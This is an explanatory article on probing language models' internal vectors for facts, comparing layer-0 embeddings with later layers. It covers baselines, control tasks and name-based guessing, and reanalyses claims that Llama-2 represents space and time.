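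Spelling alone predicts the locations of world places surprisingly well, but the probes recover most of what remains, so the models' vectors contain a good deal about location that the spelling predictor couldn't learn. For New York City, however, the floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the larger model's score and lies above the smaller model's. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which could explain the published scores. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form maps of individual cities, but Garg points out that they might instead make better use of such cues.

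The percentages are approximate. Predicting where a city lies requires knowledge that can't be learned from the training names, so Garg couldn't estimate a ceiling and set it to 1, the highest possible value. This choice can only lower a positive percentage. A better spelling-based predictor could raise the floor, which would lower the percentages further.

The unknown ceiling is no obstacle to comparing two layers. Dividing the normalised score at layer 0 by the one at the best layer cancels the headroom and leaves

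(layer-0 score − floor) / (best-layer score − floor)

which is the calculation in the table of hypothetical baselines. The floor still has to suit the question. With a constant floor, layer 0 gets credit for anything that distinguishes one subject from another, including spelling. With a spelling floor, it gets credit only for what the embedding rows have picked up beyond the letters of the name.

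The choice of floor can reverse a result. Garg also tested Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A linear probe for the colour of the disc on each square was 74% accurate. A floor that used only the square's position and the move number reached 62%, so the probe seemed to close about a third of the gap between that floor and perfect accuracy. A second floor also used which player had placed each disc, but ignored any later colour changes, and it reached 80%. The probe scored below this floor, so it no longer showed any gain. Garg therefore recommends reporting several floors, from simple to rich.

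Headroom also matters when comparing categories. In another experiment, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then switched to noisier data. The model's vectors still captured about 95% of the headroom, but the R² they added to a floor, measured by conditional probing, fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the headroom itself fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Similarly, the small layer gap for programming languages, 0.10 against 0.25 for people, could partly reflect a smaller headroom.

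Normalised scores become erratic when the floor is close to a perfect score, because the gap they are divided by is small. For probes that guess a chatbot user's level of education, Garg found a floor of 0.97 from wording alone, which gave a published probe with an accuracy of 0.93 a normalised score of −1.17. Gender, with a constant baseline of 0.875, would be prone to the same problem. In such cases it is better to report the raw scores next to the floor.

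### Is the probe reading a fact or recognising a token?

A probe with millions of weights can memorise which label goes with which token, and token identity is easiest to read near the input. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this memorisation. They gave each word in the vocabulary one random label, used wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising the labels of words it saw in training. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

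A linear probe and a small neural network predicted parts of speech almost equally well, with 97.2% and 97.3% accuracy. But the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right and the neural network got 92.8%, so the neural network's part-of-speech score is much weaker evidence that the vectors encode grammar.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may rely on word identity in the first layer and have to use something closer to grammar in the second. Layer 0 is the extreme case, because its vectors contain only token identity and whatever training has stored in the embedding rows.

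For facts, random labels have to be assigned to something the training and test sets share. Assigning them per subject would be useless, because with a subject-disjoint split no test subject appears in training. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns a random label to each position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes could exploit a vector's position. For a layer-0 probe on names, the equivalent is a random "mother tongue" for each final token, so that Johann Sebastian Bach and his son get the same one. If the probe predicts these labels well on test subjects, shared endings could explain much of its score on the real labels.

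*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a simpler control for geography. It shuffles the targets among the items, repeats this ten times, and reports how much the real probe reduces error relative to the shuffled one. Shuffling every subject's label separately also breaks the link between endings and answers, so this control works more like a constant baseline and wouldn't reveal memorised endings.

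Some researchers have criticised control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, given that people learn words by memorising them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, although another test had indicated that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. This objection applies to layer 0 too, because a probe that recognises "Bach" is reading something the vector really contains. When the control score is high, the real score could come from information about German in the row or from the probe memorising the answer for "Bach", so a high control score doesn't show that the row lacks that information.

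### The best of many layers

The best-layer score is the highest of perhaps 30 or 40 scores, while the layer-0 score is a single measurement. Each score depends partly on which subjects are in the test set, so the highest one tends to be too high by chance. With 66 test names, about as many as Ravfogel and colleagues had for programming languages, a Hits@1 of 0.5 on one relation has a standard error of 0.06. Among ten layers with the same true score and independent errors, the highest measured score would on average be nearly 0.1 too high. Real layers are tested on the same names, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. Averaging over relations reduces it further.

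The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of subjects and score it on another. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a standard method for this, choosing the layer by cross-validation within each training set and using the test set only once per split. No single layer came first in more than 16 of the 50 splits, so the best layer can also vary quite a lot from split to split.

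Estimates of the bias from choosing a layer on test data vary. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) found that, in models of brain recordings, this choice raised the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it changed whether the best layer or the output layer scored higher. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports differences of only +0.005 and −0.026 for two language models, but this check mainly concerned how many dimensions to keep.

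The most relevant estimate comes from *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026), which probed 16 language models for properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, and found an upward bias of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Ravfogel and colleagues report the top score over all layers. If they chose the layer using the test subjects, a bias of this size would hardly affect the gap of 0.25 for people, but it could account for a noticeable part of the gap of 0.10 for programming languages, which also have the fewest test names.

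### Matching the probes

A standard transformer's vectors have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so linear probes at layer 0 and layer 20 have equally many weights. But a ridge penalty can still restrict one probe more than the other. If the vectors at one layer are ten times as large, a probe there needs weights only a tenth as large to make the same predictions, so the penalty with the same λ is a hundred times weaker. Rescaling each layer's vectors to a common spread and tuning λ separately for each layer removes this advantage.

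Vector sizes differ when the comparison includes vectors from outside the model. Static word vectors, which researchers have also tested on places, often have a few hundred dimensions, while a layer-0 vector has several thousand. One solution is to compress both to the same number of dimensions, fitting the compression only on the training subjects. This doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. When Hewitt and Liang restricted their linear probe to rank 10, its part-of-speech accuracy fell by 0.2 points and its selectivity rose by 7 points.

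Conditional probing compares inputs of the same length, [B; H] and [B; 0], but a probe can overfit to the later vector H and not to zeros. With only 260 training names, this overfitting could make a useful later vector look useless. Replacing the zeros with the later vector of another, randomly chosen subject would give both probes the same opportunity to overfit.

Each layer should also be tested on the same part of the name. Acharya and colleagues tried both the last token and the average over the word's tokens. The last token was better for predicting a word's last letter, scoring 0.31 above the floor against 0.18 for the average, while the average was better for the first letter. Because the better choice depends on the attribute, fixing one in advance may underrate layer 0.

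### The steps of a sound comparison

Acharya and colleagues' study of spelling comes close to a model for such comparisons. They put each word in a sentence that asked nothing about it, kept training and test words apart, and chose layers on held-out data. Their floor was the best of several predictors that saw only simple features of the word, such as its length or the set of letters in it. Above this floor, layer 0 already held 73% of the signal for a word's last letter and a little over half for its first. Spelling is a favourable case for layer 0, since it is a property of the tokens themselves, but the same procedure would work for facts:

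1. Choose the floors before looking at any probe scores. A constant answer is the minimum, and a predictor from spelling shows whether layer 0 holds more than the letters of the name.

2. Divide the subjects into training, validation and test sets, and put all names with the same last token into the same set. A probe then can't profit from shared endings.

3. Place each name in a neutral sentence that doesn't mention the relation before the name, so that the wording doesn't favour the later layers.

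4. At each layer, try both the last token and the average over the name, with the same type of probe and the same limit on its rank. Use the validation subjects to choose between them and to set the penalty.

5. Choose the best layer on the validation subjects too, and score it once on the test subjects, alongside layer 0.

6. For each relation, report the floor, both scores and the gain of each over the floor. Average over relations only after that, so that an easy relation like gender can't hide the others.

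7. Train a further probe on the layer-0 and best-layer vectors together, to separate what the later layer adds from what it has lost.

8. Recompute the layer gap many times on random resamples of the test subjects, and repeat the experiment with other neutral sentences. When Acharya and colleagues changed only the words before the target word, accuracy shifted by 0.02 to 0.05, so a layer gap of that size could come from the choice of sentence.

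## How much do names alone give away?

Someone who has never heard of Harumi Inoue or Tommy Nilsson can still guess that the first is Japanese and the second speaks Swedish. A layer-0 probe can use the same cues, and a correct guess from a surname counts as much toward its score as a fact about the person.

### Which attributes show in a name?

A first name usually reveals gender, and a surname often points to a language or country. First names also go in and out of fashion, so they hint at when someone was born. Many company names contain the industry (Delta Air Lines) or the country (Bank of America), and many building names contain the type of building and the city (Cologne Cathedral). But it is hard to guess a film's director from its title, or a company's founding year from its name.

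The 42 relations that Ravfogel and colleagues probed cover this whole range. The grouping below is based on judgement about how such names usually work, because nobody has measured this for these lists.

| Category | Name often reveals | Name sometimes helps | Name helps little |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | gender, main language, country of birth | religion, city of birth, century of birth | occupation |
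| Companies | industry | country, headquarters, legal structure, founder | founding year |
| Buildings | type, purpose, location | style, height, floors, both year relations | architect |
| Films | work it is based on | original language, country, genre | director, producer, screenwriter, lead actor, distributor, production company, year, running time |
| Programming languages | file extension | languages that influenced it | designer, licence, year, paradigm, typing, implementation language |

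The grouping only partly fits the layer-0 scores. Films, whose titles reveal little, score lowest, as expected. But programming languages score highest, even though their names don't help with most of the relations, so their scores probably come from constant answers.

Of the facts that can be guessed from a person's name, nationality is the best measured. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) trained a linear classifier on the character n-grams of about 60,000 names. On new names, it picked the right one of 99 nationalities 48% of the time, while always guessing the same nationality would be right about 1% of the time. The right nationality was in its top three guesses for 64% of the names and in its top five for 71%, so its MRR must be at least about 0.55.

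The layer-0 probe's average of 0.44 for people isn't directly comparable with Inoshita's result, because Inoshita's classifier was trained on almost a hundred times as many names and had only 99 answers to rank. Still, a name's letters alone could clearly produce a layer-0 score this large on a relation such as country of birth.

Current language models are better at this than a spelling classifier. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini got 76% of Inoshita's names right without special training. Part of its lead may come from recognising the people, since the names come from Wikipedia. *NameBERT* (Ming, Shi and Hu, 2026) used the names of academic authors, most of whom a model is less likely to know individually. GPT-5 chose the right country out of 99 for 59% of these names, and the right group out of 12 broader ones for 79%. Many of its errors were between neighbouring countries. The name Andrey Ivanov,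 for example, is found in both Russia and Ukraine.

It is almost impossible to tell whether a model knows a person's gender or is guessing it from their name. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that three models recalled the gender of public figures with over 99.9% accuracy, but guessing from first names alone would also be right for most of those people.

### How far does a score fall without the easy guesses?

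In 2019, researchers were debating whether BERT could replace a database of facts, based on its results on LAMA, a benchmark that turns facts into sentences with a blank, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ...". *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed that BERT's answers often followed the sound of the name. BERT correctly gave French for the actor Jean Marais, but for four other French-speaking actors it gave Italian (Daniel Ceccaldi), Albanian (Orane Demazis), Spanish (Sylvia Lopez) and English (Annick Alane).

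They measured the effect by deleting questions in two steps. First they removed every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, as "Apple" does in "Apple Watch". These made up 12% of all questions. Then, for relations such as native language and place of birth, they asked BERT about each part of a person's name separately, with prompts like "Jean is a common name in the following language". If the correct answer was among BERT's top three for either part, they deleted the question about the person.

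BERT's average Hits@1 fell from 0.29 to 0.22 after the first step and to 0.20 after the second. Results differed greatly between relations.

| Relation | Hits@1, all questions | Hits@1, after both steps | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named after | 0.62 | 0.05 | 160 of 645 |
| Manufacturer | 0.86 | 0.31 | 191 of 982 |
| Native language | 0.72 | 0.46 | 415 of 977 |
| Place of birth (T-REx) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 728 of 944 |
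| Record label | 0.10 | 0.10 | 428 of 429 |
| Date of birth | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1,825 of 1,825 |

These figures imply that BERT answered about 92% of the deleted native-language questions correctly, twice its rate on those that remained. It might have answered some of the deleted questions correctly without help from the names, and the remaining questions could be harder for reasons unrelated to names. To check, Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a single vector for the person or thing, learned from Wikipedia and mapped into BERT's embedding space. With these vectors, deleting the questions lowered BERT's Hits@1 only from 0.29 to 0.28, so the remaining questions were not much harder in themselves, and most of the original drop came from the loss of helpful names.

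Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, went further and dropped the language model. They trained fastText vectors on Wikipedia. For each question, the candidates are all the answers that occur for that relation, and the method picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the subject's vector. It gets no other information about which relation the question is about, so it can give absurd answers, such as that Ukraine shares a border with Ukraine.

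With a vocabulary of a million entries, this method had a Hits@1 of 0.41, against 0.40 for BERT choosing from the same candidates. On the questions left after the deletions, it scored 0.33 and BERT scored 0.31. Static vectors can thus hold more information than a name suggests. For example, they correctly gave Apple as Steve Wozniak's employer, where BERT gave CBS. They also made typical name-based errors, such as giving Irish as the language of the American philosopher William James.

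The result depends heavily on the vocabulary. When Dufter and colleagues split names into BERT's own 30,000 tokens and averaged the fastText vectors of the pieces, Hits@1 on the remaining questions fell to 0.17, below the 0.24 that always giving the most common answer would have scored. With a vocabulary of 120,000, closer to the size that current models use, the method reached only 0.25. The vector for a whole word like "Wozniak" can reflect the person who bears the name, but vectors for fragments shared by many names mostly can't. A trained probe should do better than this nearest-neighbour method, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a language model's own embedding rows contain.

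### Does a guess look different inside the model?

Deleting questions shows how much of a benchmark score could come from guessing, but not which answers are guesses. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces PRISM, a dataset that separates four kinds of prediction, with separate versions for GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2.

An answer counts as exact fact recall only if it is correct, appears among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question, and concerns a subject that is fairly popular on Wikipedia. It also must not overlap with the subject's name, be a place the model associates with that name in general, or be an answer the model still gives when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the name.

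For heuristics recall, the researchers made up names that match nobody in Wikidata and kept the confident predictions that only one of the three cues would explain. Guesswork covers predictions that the model makes about little-known real subjects for only one wording. The fourth kind, generic language modelling, consists of ordinary sentences that ask for no fact.

They then tested how much each prediction depends on the subject. In GPT-2 XL, they stopped the final position from attending to the name in nine consecutive layers at a time and recorded the largest drop in the predicted word's probability.

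| Kind of prediction | Example | Samples | Drop without attention to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore* | 1,322 | 80% |
| Guesswork | Joseph Clay was originally from *Ohio* | 3,282 | 40% |
| Heuristics recall | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of *Japan* | 8,352 | almost none |
| Generic language modelling | ordinary Wikipedia sentences | 1,000 | 7% |

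The result for heuristics recall is surprising because the probability fell only slightly even for guesses that have to use the name, such as that Hirashima Hideyoshi is Japanese. The category also includes answers that the wording alone suggests, such as Canada for the invented Balo Windhair, and these should survive without the name. For the name-based guesses, information about the name may have reached the final position in layers outside the blocked nine. Saynova and colleagues say the small effect needs further analysis, so the experiment doesn't show at which layer a name-based guess arises.

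In a second experiment, they added noise to the name's embeddings, then restored the original vectors one place at a time to see which restoration brought the answer back. For exact fact recall, the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token mattered most, as earlier researchers had reported for factual recall in general. For heuristics recall, no position stood out.

A mixture of equal parts exact recall, heuristics and guesswork again showed the middle-layer pattern, even though two thirds of the samples didn't show it on their own, so an average can hide the guesses. The exact-recall subjects are also real and popular, while the heuristics subjects are invented. Some of the contrast between the groups may therefore come from how familiar the names are rather than how the model arrives at its answer.

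Saynova and colleagues also examined CounterFact, which much earlier work used, including that of Geva and colleagues. Of the 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, 510 contain a cue that could have produced the answer. They could test for a name cue in 205 facts about people, and their breakdown implies that 175 of these (85%) had one, although a footnote gives 92.5%. The model may still have recalled a fact that contains a cue, but without a control for names, its correct answers on these facts are weak evidence of recall.

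A strong name cue can also mislead probes. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on invented biographies in which a surname predicted an attribute, such as the city of birth, with an adjustable probability. They then used confidence measures and linear probes to distinguish the models' true answers from their false ones. These methods became much less accurate as the link between surname and attribute grew stronger, so a confident guess from a surname can be hard to tell from knowledge even in the later layers.

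Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, found some evidence in the other direction, as only a small share of their probes' errors were consistent with relying on particular words as a shortcut. But their probes had to identify the relation between two things in a sentence, such as parent and child, rather than supply a missing attribute, so the result has little bearing on whether a layer-0 probe guesses from names.

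### Does a hit from a surname count?

A correct prediction from a surname shows that the attribute is decodable, but it isn't evidence that the model has retrieved anything about the person. As with the two Bachs, splitting the data by subject doesn't solve this problem, because people in the training and test sets can share a German-sounding surname.

One could reply that such regularities are themselves learned knowledge. The model has no access to the letters inside a token, so if Merkel's row contains a German signal, the model learned it from the texts in which the token appeared. It is a fact about the world that Merkel is a German surname, and for an obscure person such a fact may be the best available evidence. Inoshita likewise attributes the language models' lead over spelling classifiers to world knowledge.

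The reply is right that a layer-0 score reflects something the model has learned. But a fact about a surname applies to everyone who has it, while recall of a person's mother tongue also has to work for people whose surname suggests the wrong language. With a rare surname, the association can also come from one person. GPT-2 XL linked the invented Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. If the embedding rows for "Schopenhauer" already contain that association, layer 0 does hold a fact about a real person, but it applies the fact to everyone with the surname.

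### A test with misleading names

For people like Daniel Ceccaldi, whose language doesn't match his surname, we can distinguish guessing from knowing. A probe that relies on his name should predict Italian, while one that reads a fact about him should predict French.

Researchers would first need an independent way to guess a person's language from their name, such as a spelling classifier trained on other names. If they instead chose people whom the layer-0 probe gets wrong, the selection itself would guarantee that layer 0 failed. (Poerner and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when choosing what to delete, because they used BERT itself to identify helpful names.) The researchers would then keep only people whose language the model gives correctly when asked, and pair each with someone of similar fame who speaks the same language and has a typical name for it.

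In an ordinary list of people, names predict language so well that a probe trained on the list may rely on them and ignore weaker information about the individual. A second probe should therefore be trained on a list where names don't help, because people with Italian-sounding names have the same mix of languages as everyone else.

At each layer, the researchers would count how often the probe gives the true language, the one the name suggests, or another. Suppose 80 of 100 people have typical names and 20 have misleading ones. A layer-0 probe that uses only names could get all 80 right and none of the 20. A best-layer probe might get 78 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. The overall scores would be 0.80 and 0.90, a gap of 0.10, but the gap on the misleading names would be 0.60. Averages over ordinary lists can therefore make layer 0 look much closer to the best layer than it is for facts about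 individuals.

A constant baseline is especially important here because many people with misleading names are descendants of immigrants to English-speaking countries, so a probe that always predicts "English" could do well on them. The list should also include people with English-sounding names who speak another language. If a layer-0 probe still beats the constant baseline on misleading names, the rows probably contain some information about the people themselves.

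Another way to exclude guesses is to ask only for facts that the name doesn't reveal. Li and Shi (2026) did this in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, which tested how many of 36 language models recognise a given person or project. They gave no credit for nationality, or for an employer that a model could infer from the name. Invented people scored at most 0.02 out of 1. Invented research papers scored 0.06, because models could guess some facts from the descriptive titles. For a layer-0 probe, occupation would be a better relation than main language, although the Schopenhauer case shows that even occupation isn't completely safe from guessing.

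Researchers could also test two names for the same person. Freddie Mercury was born Farrokh Bulsara, and the two names share no words. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's accuracy under one name depends partly on how often texts mention the same person or thing under all its names, so models connect the names to some extent. If a probe gave different answers for Mercury and Bulsara at layer 0 but the same correct answer at a later layer, the layers in between would have linked both names to the same man.

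## What separates layer 0 from the best layer for places and dates?

Unlike layer 0, a later layer has access to the whole name and can represent the particular person or place the name refers to. It may also add information that no fixed vector holds. For places and dates, Barenholtz made enough comparisons to estimate how much each of these three advantages contributes to the gap between layer 0 and the best layer. The first two account for nearly all of the gap for year of death but leave a sizeable part of it unexplained for coordinates.

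### The claim that Llama-2 represents space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only a huge collection of superficial statistics or something closer to a model of the world. Their probes could read coordinates and dates from Llama-2 quite accurately. They took this as evidence for the latter and wrote that such models have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

Several of their results support the claim that the information is present and easy to read. A small neural network did hardly better than a linear probe, with an R² of 0.90 against 0.88 for world places in the 7-billion-parameter model. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, so the model represents the location even without being asked. Scores rose steadily over the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

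That rise looks like a model working out where a place is, but their sweep left out layer 0.

### From the last token to the whole name

Barenholtz reran the probes on the same 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, adding layer 0. The models, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, received each name without a surrounding sentence. The best layer, chosen using validation data from the training set, was layer 24 of 32 for Llama on both datasets. At that layer, the probes closely reproduced the published scores.

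The study also trained the same kind of probe on static word vectors from GloVe and Word2Vec, averaged over the words in each name. The table shows R² on about 7,000 test names per dataset.

| Vector | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec, average over the name | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 0, last token | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
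| Pythia-2.8B, layer 0, average over the name | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, best layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, average over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

For year of death, the gap between layer 0 and the best layer in Llama is 0.47. Averaging the embedding rows of the whole name gains 0.21, or about 45% of the gap, without running any of the model's blocks. For latitude and longitude, averaging gains only 0.04, roughly a tenth of the gap.

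The makeup of the list probably explains why the last token does so well on places. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in their data than any other country. About a quarter of the names also came with a state or province, which they moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe given only "station" or "County" can therefore guess Britain or the United States, which is already fairly accurate on the scale of a world map. Adding "Iowa" improves the guess by a few hundred kilometres, which hardly changes R². The last token of a person's name is a weaker clue to the century, though a full name such as "Blanche of Castile" sounds medieval.

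Llama's embedding rows, once averaged, do about as well as the static word vectors. So for places and dates, a large language model's lookup table seems to hold about as much information as a much simpler method can learn from which words occur together. For places, it may hold no more than the spelling of their names, since Garg's spelling-based predictor reached 0.61 on the same dataset.

In 2021, static vectors still looked competitive with whole language models. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* tested 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. With a linear probe, Word2Vec reduced the error by 50% compared with shuffled coordinates, and the best language model, BERT-large, reduced it by 56%. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec was ahead, at 67% against 59%. Average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, enough to identify the continent but little more. Gurnee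 and Tegmark attributed these results to the models' small size, as the largest had 345 million parameters. Barenholtz's results support this explanation, because Llama-2-7B beats GloVe by 0.28 to 0.41, depending on the target.

### From the name to the person or place

Even an average over the whole name can't distinguish London in England from London in Ontario. To find out how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Training fits each article's vector to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles it shares links with. The two Londons therefore have different vectors. Nothing processes the name, but someone has to look up which article it refers to.

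Such vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The next table covers only those items, so its scores differ from those above.

| Vector | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, identified entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
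| Pythia-2.8B, best layer | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The first two rows come from the same text and training, so the difference between them shows how much identifying the entity helps. For year of death, identifying the entity closes 0.15 of the 0.17 gap between the averaged words and Llama, and the small remaining difference could be due to chance. It closes 0.18 of the 0.28 gap for latitude and 0.13 of the 0.24 gap for longitude.

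If the same proportions hold for the part of Llama's layer gap that averaging leaves open, the whole gap divides roughly like this:

| Step | Year of death | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the last token to the whole name | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| From the name to the identified entity | about 0.23 | about 0.23 | about 0.15 |
| What the entity vector doesn't supply | about 0.03 | about 0.12 | about 0.13 |
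| Layer gap | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Only the first and last rows are measurements. The other two combine results from different vectors and different sets of items. Items with an entity vector are also easier for every method, by 0.13 to 0.28. The entity vectors have an advantage over Llama because they come with the name already resolved and were learned from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. The second step therefore shows that a fixed vector per entity would be enough to explain this part of the gap, but not that Llama retrieves anything like one.

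The split also depends on the measure. The entity vectors and Pythia have about the same R² on coordinates, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² is based on squared errors, so Pythia must place most names fairly well and a few very badly, perhaps on the wrong continent. For places, identifying the entity accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement from the averaged words to Llama by median error, compared with more than half by R². For the typical place, then, most of the improvement comes from something the entity vectors lack.

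### Does the probe find the place or only the country?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a possible objection to their own result. If the model's vectors contain a separate yes-or-no signal for each country, a probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training data and put every French town in the middle of France. It would score well, but the map would be in the probe, and the model's vectors would contain only which country each town belongs to.

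Barenholtz tested how well country or century alone predicts the answer. A predictor that is given each place's true country, and always answers with that country's average coordinates, reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. One that is given the century in which a person died reaches 1.00 after rounding. Both score well above Llama, so sorting names into the right country or century would be more than enough to produce Llama's scores.

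To measure how well a probe locates places within a country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. A probe that captures only the country scores zero. Llama's score rose from 0.10 at layer 0 to 0.35 at its best layer for latitude, and from 0.05 to 0.23 for longitude. Within centuries, the correlation for year of death rose from 0.05 to 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that most of the gain over static vectors is coarse sorting, and that the finer order expected of a map or timeline is weak in every vector tested.

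For dates, this conclusion is less telling than it seems, because a blurred timeline would give the same result. Suppose that the probe reads each true value with a random error that is equally large everywhere. If w is the share of the total variance that lies within groups, the expected correlation within groups is

r = √( w / (w + (1 − R²)/R²) )

where (1 − R²)/R² is the error variance divided by the variance of the true values. For centuries, w is only 0.004, because a hundred years is very little in a dataset that spans almost 2,800. For countries, it is 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude. Barenholtz doesn't make this comparison, but the published figures are enough to do it.

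| Best-layer probe | R² | r expected from even blurring | r measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, latitude | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2-7B, longitude | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B, latitude | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-2.8B, longitude | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The measured correlations for dates are what probes with equally large errors all along the timeline would produce, so they are no evidence that the models only sort people into centuries. For places, the correlations are clearly lower than equally large errors across the map would produce, so the probes seem to rely on the country more than on the position within it.

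### What remains after removing the country?

In another set of tests, Barenholtz removed information from the best-layer vectors and fitted a new probe to the rest. The first step was to remove everything that a linear map could predict from the averaged static word vectors. This removed a third or less of the variance in Llama's vectors, but R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions had almost no effect. Most of what the probe reads at the best layer therefore overlaps with simple word associations.

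The overlap could consist entirely of information about countries and centuries, since both kinds of vector reflect them. So Barenholtz also removed everything a linear map could predict from the country or century alone. The new probe's R² dropped to 0.01 or less, as expected if the score comes from group membership. But within countries, its correlation with the true position was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe.

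The original probe was trained to minimise its error over the whole world, and only 3–4% of the variance in coordinates lies within countries, so using information about where in France a town is would have reduced that error very little. Llama's vectors contain a good deal more of this information than the weak order within countries suggests. Barenholtz reports this test only at the best layer, so it's unclear how much of the information is already there at layer 0.

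Most of it doesn't seem to come from simple word associations. After Barenholtz also removed the part of the static word vectors that goes beyond country membership, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. For dates, however, the correlation within centuries fell from 0.13 to 0.03. The test used averaged word vectors, and vectors for identified entities might account for more.

### Regions and periods the probe hasn't seen

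If a model has a map, a probe trained on part of it should work on the rest. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the training data. They measured how often the probe put another place closer to the target's true location than it put the target itself, which would happen half the time by chance. For Llama-2-7B, leaving out countries raised this rate from 7% to 17%. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. When they left out a century of historical figures, the rate barely changed, from 12.9% to 13.3%.

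When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, the probes failed on every type of vector. Llama's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than always guessing the average. With the Americas left out, the median error for their longitude was 152 degrees. This is a very hard test, though, because nearly all places far west of Greenwich are in the Americas, so a probe trained without them has to extrapolate far beyond its training range. Even if the model had an accurate map, the probe could fail because the map's coordinates weren't linearly related to longitude.

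Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and left out each in turn. Llama scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while every static vector tested scored below zero. These included the entity vectors, which scored −0.27 despite matching Llama on a random split. Both models' scores are low, but the difference is some evidence that the later layers organise dates in a way that carries over better to unseen periods.

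Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found similar limits without training a probe. They used embedding models, which return one vector for a whole text after all their layers have run. They built an axis for latitude or longitude from the differences between the vectors of just two pairs of places at opposite extremes, then projected other places onto it. The projections correlated with the true values at 0.80 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

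The same method put US presidential speeches in roughly chronological order. On daily news from 2020 to 2025, it worked for dates between the examples that defined the axis but not reliably for dates beyond them. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the axis follows the changing topics of the news rather than time itself. They also found that the Statue of Liberty was placed far from New York, possibly because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words. So the ordinary meanings of the words in a name may still distort its position, even after the last layer.

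### Word associations or a model of the world?

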